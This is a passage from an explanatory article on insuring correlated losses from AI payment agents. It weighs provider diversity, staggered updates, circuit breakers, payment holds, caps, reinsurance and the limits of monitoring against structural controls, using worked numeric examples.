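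Contracts must also specify whether 500 wrong payments after one bad update count as one loss or 500. If each costs $112 and the policy has a $1,000 deductible per loss, the insurer owes nothing for 500 separate losses but $55,000 for a single one. If the policy instead has no deductible and a limit of $20,000 per loss, the insurer owes $56,000 for separate losses and $20,000 for a single one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

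### Are the warnings overblown?

Trout and colleagues say the evidence suggests that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable through exclusions. Most uses are still narrow, security researchers rather than criminals found most of the known weaknesses, and strange behaviour among groups of agents has not yet caused a catastrophic loss. The market is also small enough that private insurers could have covered the losses even if every purchase agents made through Stripe's wallet in the busiest shopping week of 2026 had failed.

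AIUC also compared reported incidents with the use of advanced AI from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while use grew about four and a half times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The company considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even with better data, a falling average would be of little help in judging whether failures tend to happen together.

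Some of the people who warn about AI risk would also profit from new insurance cover. The head of AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re predicts that exclusions will create "repurchase demand", meaning customers will pay to get back cover they used to have. Staff at AIUC, which develops a certification standard for AI agents, helped write the recommendation that insurers reward firms for adopting robust standards. The work discloses this conflict of interest.

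AIUC estimates that some $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. It started from the International Monetary Fund's forecast of gains from AI and varied a score for how ready the United States is for AI, from 0.71 in a bad case to 0.79 in a good one. AIUC chose those values itself, so the estimate isn't evidence of how much insurers matter.

The warnings could be true even though their sources have a commercial interest. Anyone can read a policy and see that it neither mentions nor excludes AI. The lack of large losses so far is also weak evidence about the risk of rare shocks.

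### What each measure can change

Some measures reduce the size or duration of a shared fault, while others only change who pays for it. The table applies several of these measures to the insurer with 100 customers on one model, under the optimistic assumption that everyone recognises failures promptly.

| Measure | What it changes | Capital per firm | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
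| None | | $100,000 | |
| Spread equally over three independent providers | Size of each shock | $46,000 | Tricks that fool every model |
| Update customers in ten groups, a day apart | Number of customers a bad update reaches | $10,000 | Faults that take longer than a day to find |
| Halt each firm's agents after 26 failures in a day | Length of the shock | $4,000 | Payments already sent in one batch |
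| Hold payments for a day and cancel the wrong ones | Cost of each failure | $1,700 | Goods already shipped and data already leaked |
| Cap the insurer's payout per model version | Insurer's share of the loss | Depends on the cap | Customers' losses above the cap |
| Reinsurance or a public backstop | Who pays | Depends on the contract | The failures themselves |

An insurer can benefit from having its customers spread across several providers, even if each customer uses only one. With ten equal and independent providers, the capital would fall to about $23,000 per firm, but three companies dominate the market.

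A firm gains little from splitting its transactions between two models if the second fails more often. Moving half of the transactions to another provider would reduce the capital the firm needs by about $28,000, which is worth $2,800 a year at a 10% return. If the second model's failure rate were 0.1014% instead of 0.1%, the extra failures would roughly cancel that saving. With the rarer shock that makes half of all payments fail, the second model could fail about 14% more often before the firm lost money. Diversity is therefore most useful against severe faults, and the earlier measurements suggest that a different provider offers only limited protection against shared mistakes.

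Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents can move together even if each runs a different model and suffers only independent shocks. In their model, agents copy part of their peers' average behaviour. If each agent adds a fraction *λ* of that average to its own tendency to take risks, the average is multiplied by 1/(1 − *λ*). This multiplier is 1.25 when *λ* is 0.2. If all agents copy more under stress and *λ* rises to 0.6, the multiplier rises to 2.5 and the group's average risk-taking doubles. Buying models from more providers would not prevent this, although giving agents different surroundings and information might.

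In the example, staggered updates require less capital than ten providers. Both limit each bad update to a tenth of the customers, but ten providers produce ten times as many bad updates. The saving in capital depends on finding the fault before the next group updates. Anthropic took a month to fix its routing bug, by which time all ten groups would have been using the faulty system. Customers also can't postpone a change that a provider makes to its own servers. A slow rollout delays repairs as well as faults, and Trout and colleagues count rapid repairs among the reasons accumulation risk is lower than it might be.

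The right threshold for an automatic halt depends on what makes failures cluster. If the firm's only shared danger is the sudden shock, a halt after 26 failures would stop agents needlessly about once in two centuries. If the failure rate instead varies smoothly from day to day, as in the beta-binomial example, the same halt would stop them on roughly one day in ten. A halt can also make payments miss their deadlines. Trout and colleagues want circuit breakers, similar to trading halts on stock exchanges, that could isolate whole groups of agents. They say that existing limits mostly help single organisations manage their load and would not contain harmful behaviour across many organisations.

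Holding payments gives the firm time to detect a fault, but the hold has to be long compared with the time detection takes. If each payment is held for two days and a fault goes undetected for 30 days, only the last two days' payments, about 7% of the total, are still pending when it is found. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the recoverable share of a loss by multiplying the chance of detecting the harm in time by the chance of repairing it once detected. If both chances are 90%, the share is 81%. If an attacker hides the evidence and cuts the chance of detection to 30%, the share falls to 27%, even though the bank is just as willing to reverse payments.

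A cap per model version can mean a limit on what the insurer pays or a limit on what agents may do. On a shock day, the 100 firms lose about $5.6 million in total. An insurer that pays no more than $2 million for faults in one version protects itself, but its customers bear the remaining loss of about $3.6 million. A limit on how much money agents running a new version can move reduces the total loss.

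Limits on each customer are a poor substitute for a cap on the total. Gomes simulated 10,000 heavy software users who each paid $50 a week and could use services worth up to $1,000. Even with that cap, they cost the seller an average of $5.4 million a week and brought in only $500,000. A cap of $5,000 affected only 0.6% of users and hardly changed the total.

To enforce a cap per version, an insurer has to know which version each customer uses. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks even the share of agents that depend on the same three providers. They suggest that AI companies could supply this information, along with how often an agent makes payments. The insurer would also need to know where each model runs, because of faults like the Claude bugs of August 2025.

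Reinsurance moves part of the loss to another insurer, which may cover several insurers whose customers all use the same model. Catastrophe bonds move part of the loss to investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster happens. This protection is expensive because investors put up the full amount in advance. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber market.

Public backstops have a mixed record. In US nuclear power, private insurers pay the first $500 million or so of an accident, the industry pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that. Trout and colleagues report that this arrangement has earned the government a modest profit. The US backstop for terrorism insurance brought insurers back to the market after 2001, but it is an outright subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it encouraged carelessness. They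 would reserve public money for AI catastrophes above about $50 billion, far more than the present market for agent payments could lose.

### Can monitoring remove the shared risk?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only limits set in advance, not monitoring, can remove the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible. Such limits include withholding some permissions from agents, requiring separate approval for irreversible actions, and depending less on any one foundation model.

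A calculation for a single agent supports this. Under the worst conditions considered, the agent causes an irreversible loss of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of episodes. These episodes make up 59% of the worst 1%, so expected shortfall, the average loss across that worst 1%, is at least 59% of $50,000, or about $29,500, even if no other episode causes a loss. The institution in the example accepts an expected shortfall of no more than $2,500. In a simulation, where irreversible losses are often much larger than $50,000, expected shortfall is about $148,000.

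The argument then depends on the assumption that neither review nor measures to reverse harm affect these losses. If so, no amount of spending on either can meet the limit, and the institution has to block nearly all such actions in advance, about 99% of them in the cheapest solution. A later chapter extends the conclusion to continuous monitoring under an assumption called commit-exogeneity, which in effect means that the monitor does not change the rate of irreversible commitments.

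Nagaraj and Lee concede that the result weakens if a reviewer can stop an irreversible action before it happens. An earlier simulation in the same work includes such reviewers, who block 90% of the harmful actions they examine. If review stops a share *q* of the irreversible losses, expected shortfall falls to 1 − *q* times its original size. Cutting it from $148,000 to $2,500 requires a *q* of about 98.3%, so reviewing every action once at the 90% rate would not be enough.

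Two reviews that each stop 90% would together stop 99% if their misses were independent, and expected shortfall would fall to about $1,500. But if the correlation between their misses were above about 0.08, the two reviews would again fail to meet the limit. The pairs of agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested had far higher correlations. Those agents were not reviewers, but the result suggests that relying on two similar models is risky. Review can therefore replace a structural limit only if it is very good or if the reviewers make different mistakes, as a person and a fixed spending rule might.

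Part of the disagreement is over what to call prevention and what to call review. Nagaraj and Lee count a separate approval process for irreversible actions as prevention, although many firms would call it review. A hold on payments has a similar effect, because an alarm during the hold can still stop the money from leaving. Whether someone can act before a payment becomes final matters more than what the control is called.

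Their claim that harm from agents has no equivalent of bank capital also applies less to payment losses than to other harms. They give three reasons for it: different kinds of harm have no common unit, one safeguard can't replace another, and money held in reserve can't undo an irreversible action. A reserve can't recover leaked data, but it can repay a customer whose agent sent $80,000 to a thief, even if the transfer can't be reversed. Society has still lost something because the thief keeps the money, and the insurer must have enough capital to pay many such claims at once.

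Evidence that monitoring works comes mainly from cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of large US cyber insurers consistently paid out a much smaller share of their premiums than the overall market, and attribute this partly to active help with customers' security. But they ranked the insurers by that same share, so the best quarter would look better even if the differences were due to luck. They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. Insurers may have accepted safer firms, so this comparison is only suggestive.

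The risk of deliberate attack is a stronger argument for structural limits. Nagaraj and Lee point out that attackers gain more from breaking a shared model when more agents use it, while the cost of finding a weakness may not rise. If an attack costs $1 million to develop and would steal $5,000 from each firm, it loses money against 100 firms and earns $4 million against 1,000. Spreading firms across models can therefore make attacks less frequent as well as smaller, a benefit that the capital figures above leave out. Better detection may also push attackers towards irreversible transfers, so a firm could have fewer losses overall but more of the worst ones.

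A single firm has too little reason to prevent such attacks, because it pays the full cost of its own limits while other firms share the benefit. In the paper's model, this underinvestment is greatest for the firms from which failures spread furthest. The paper uses the model to argue that limits should be regulated instead of left to each firm. It leaves open how to estimate that spread from real data, so the model does not yet show how strict the rules should be.
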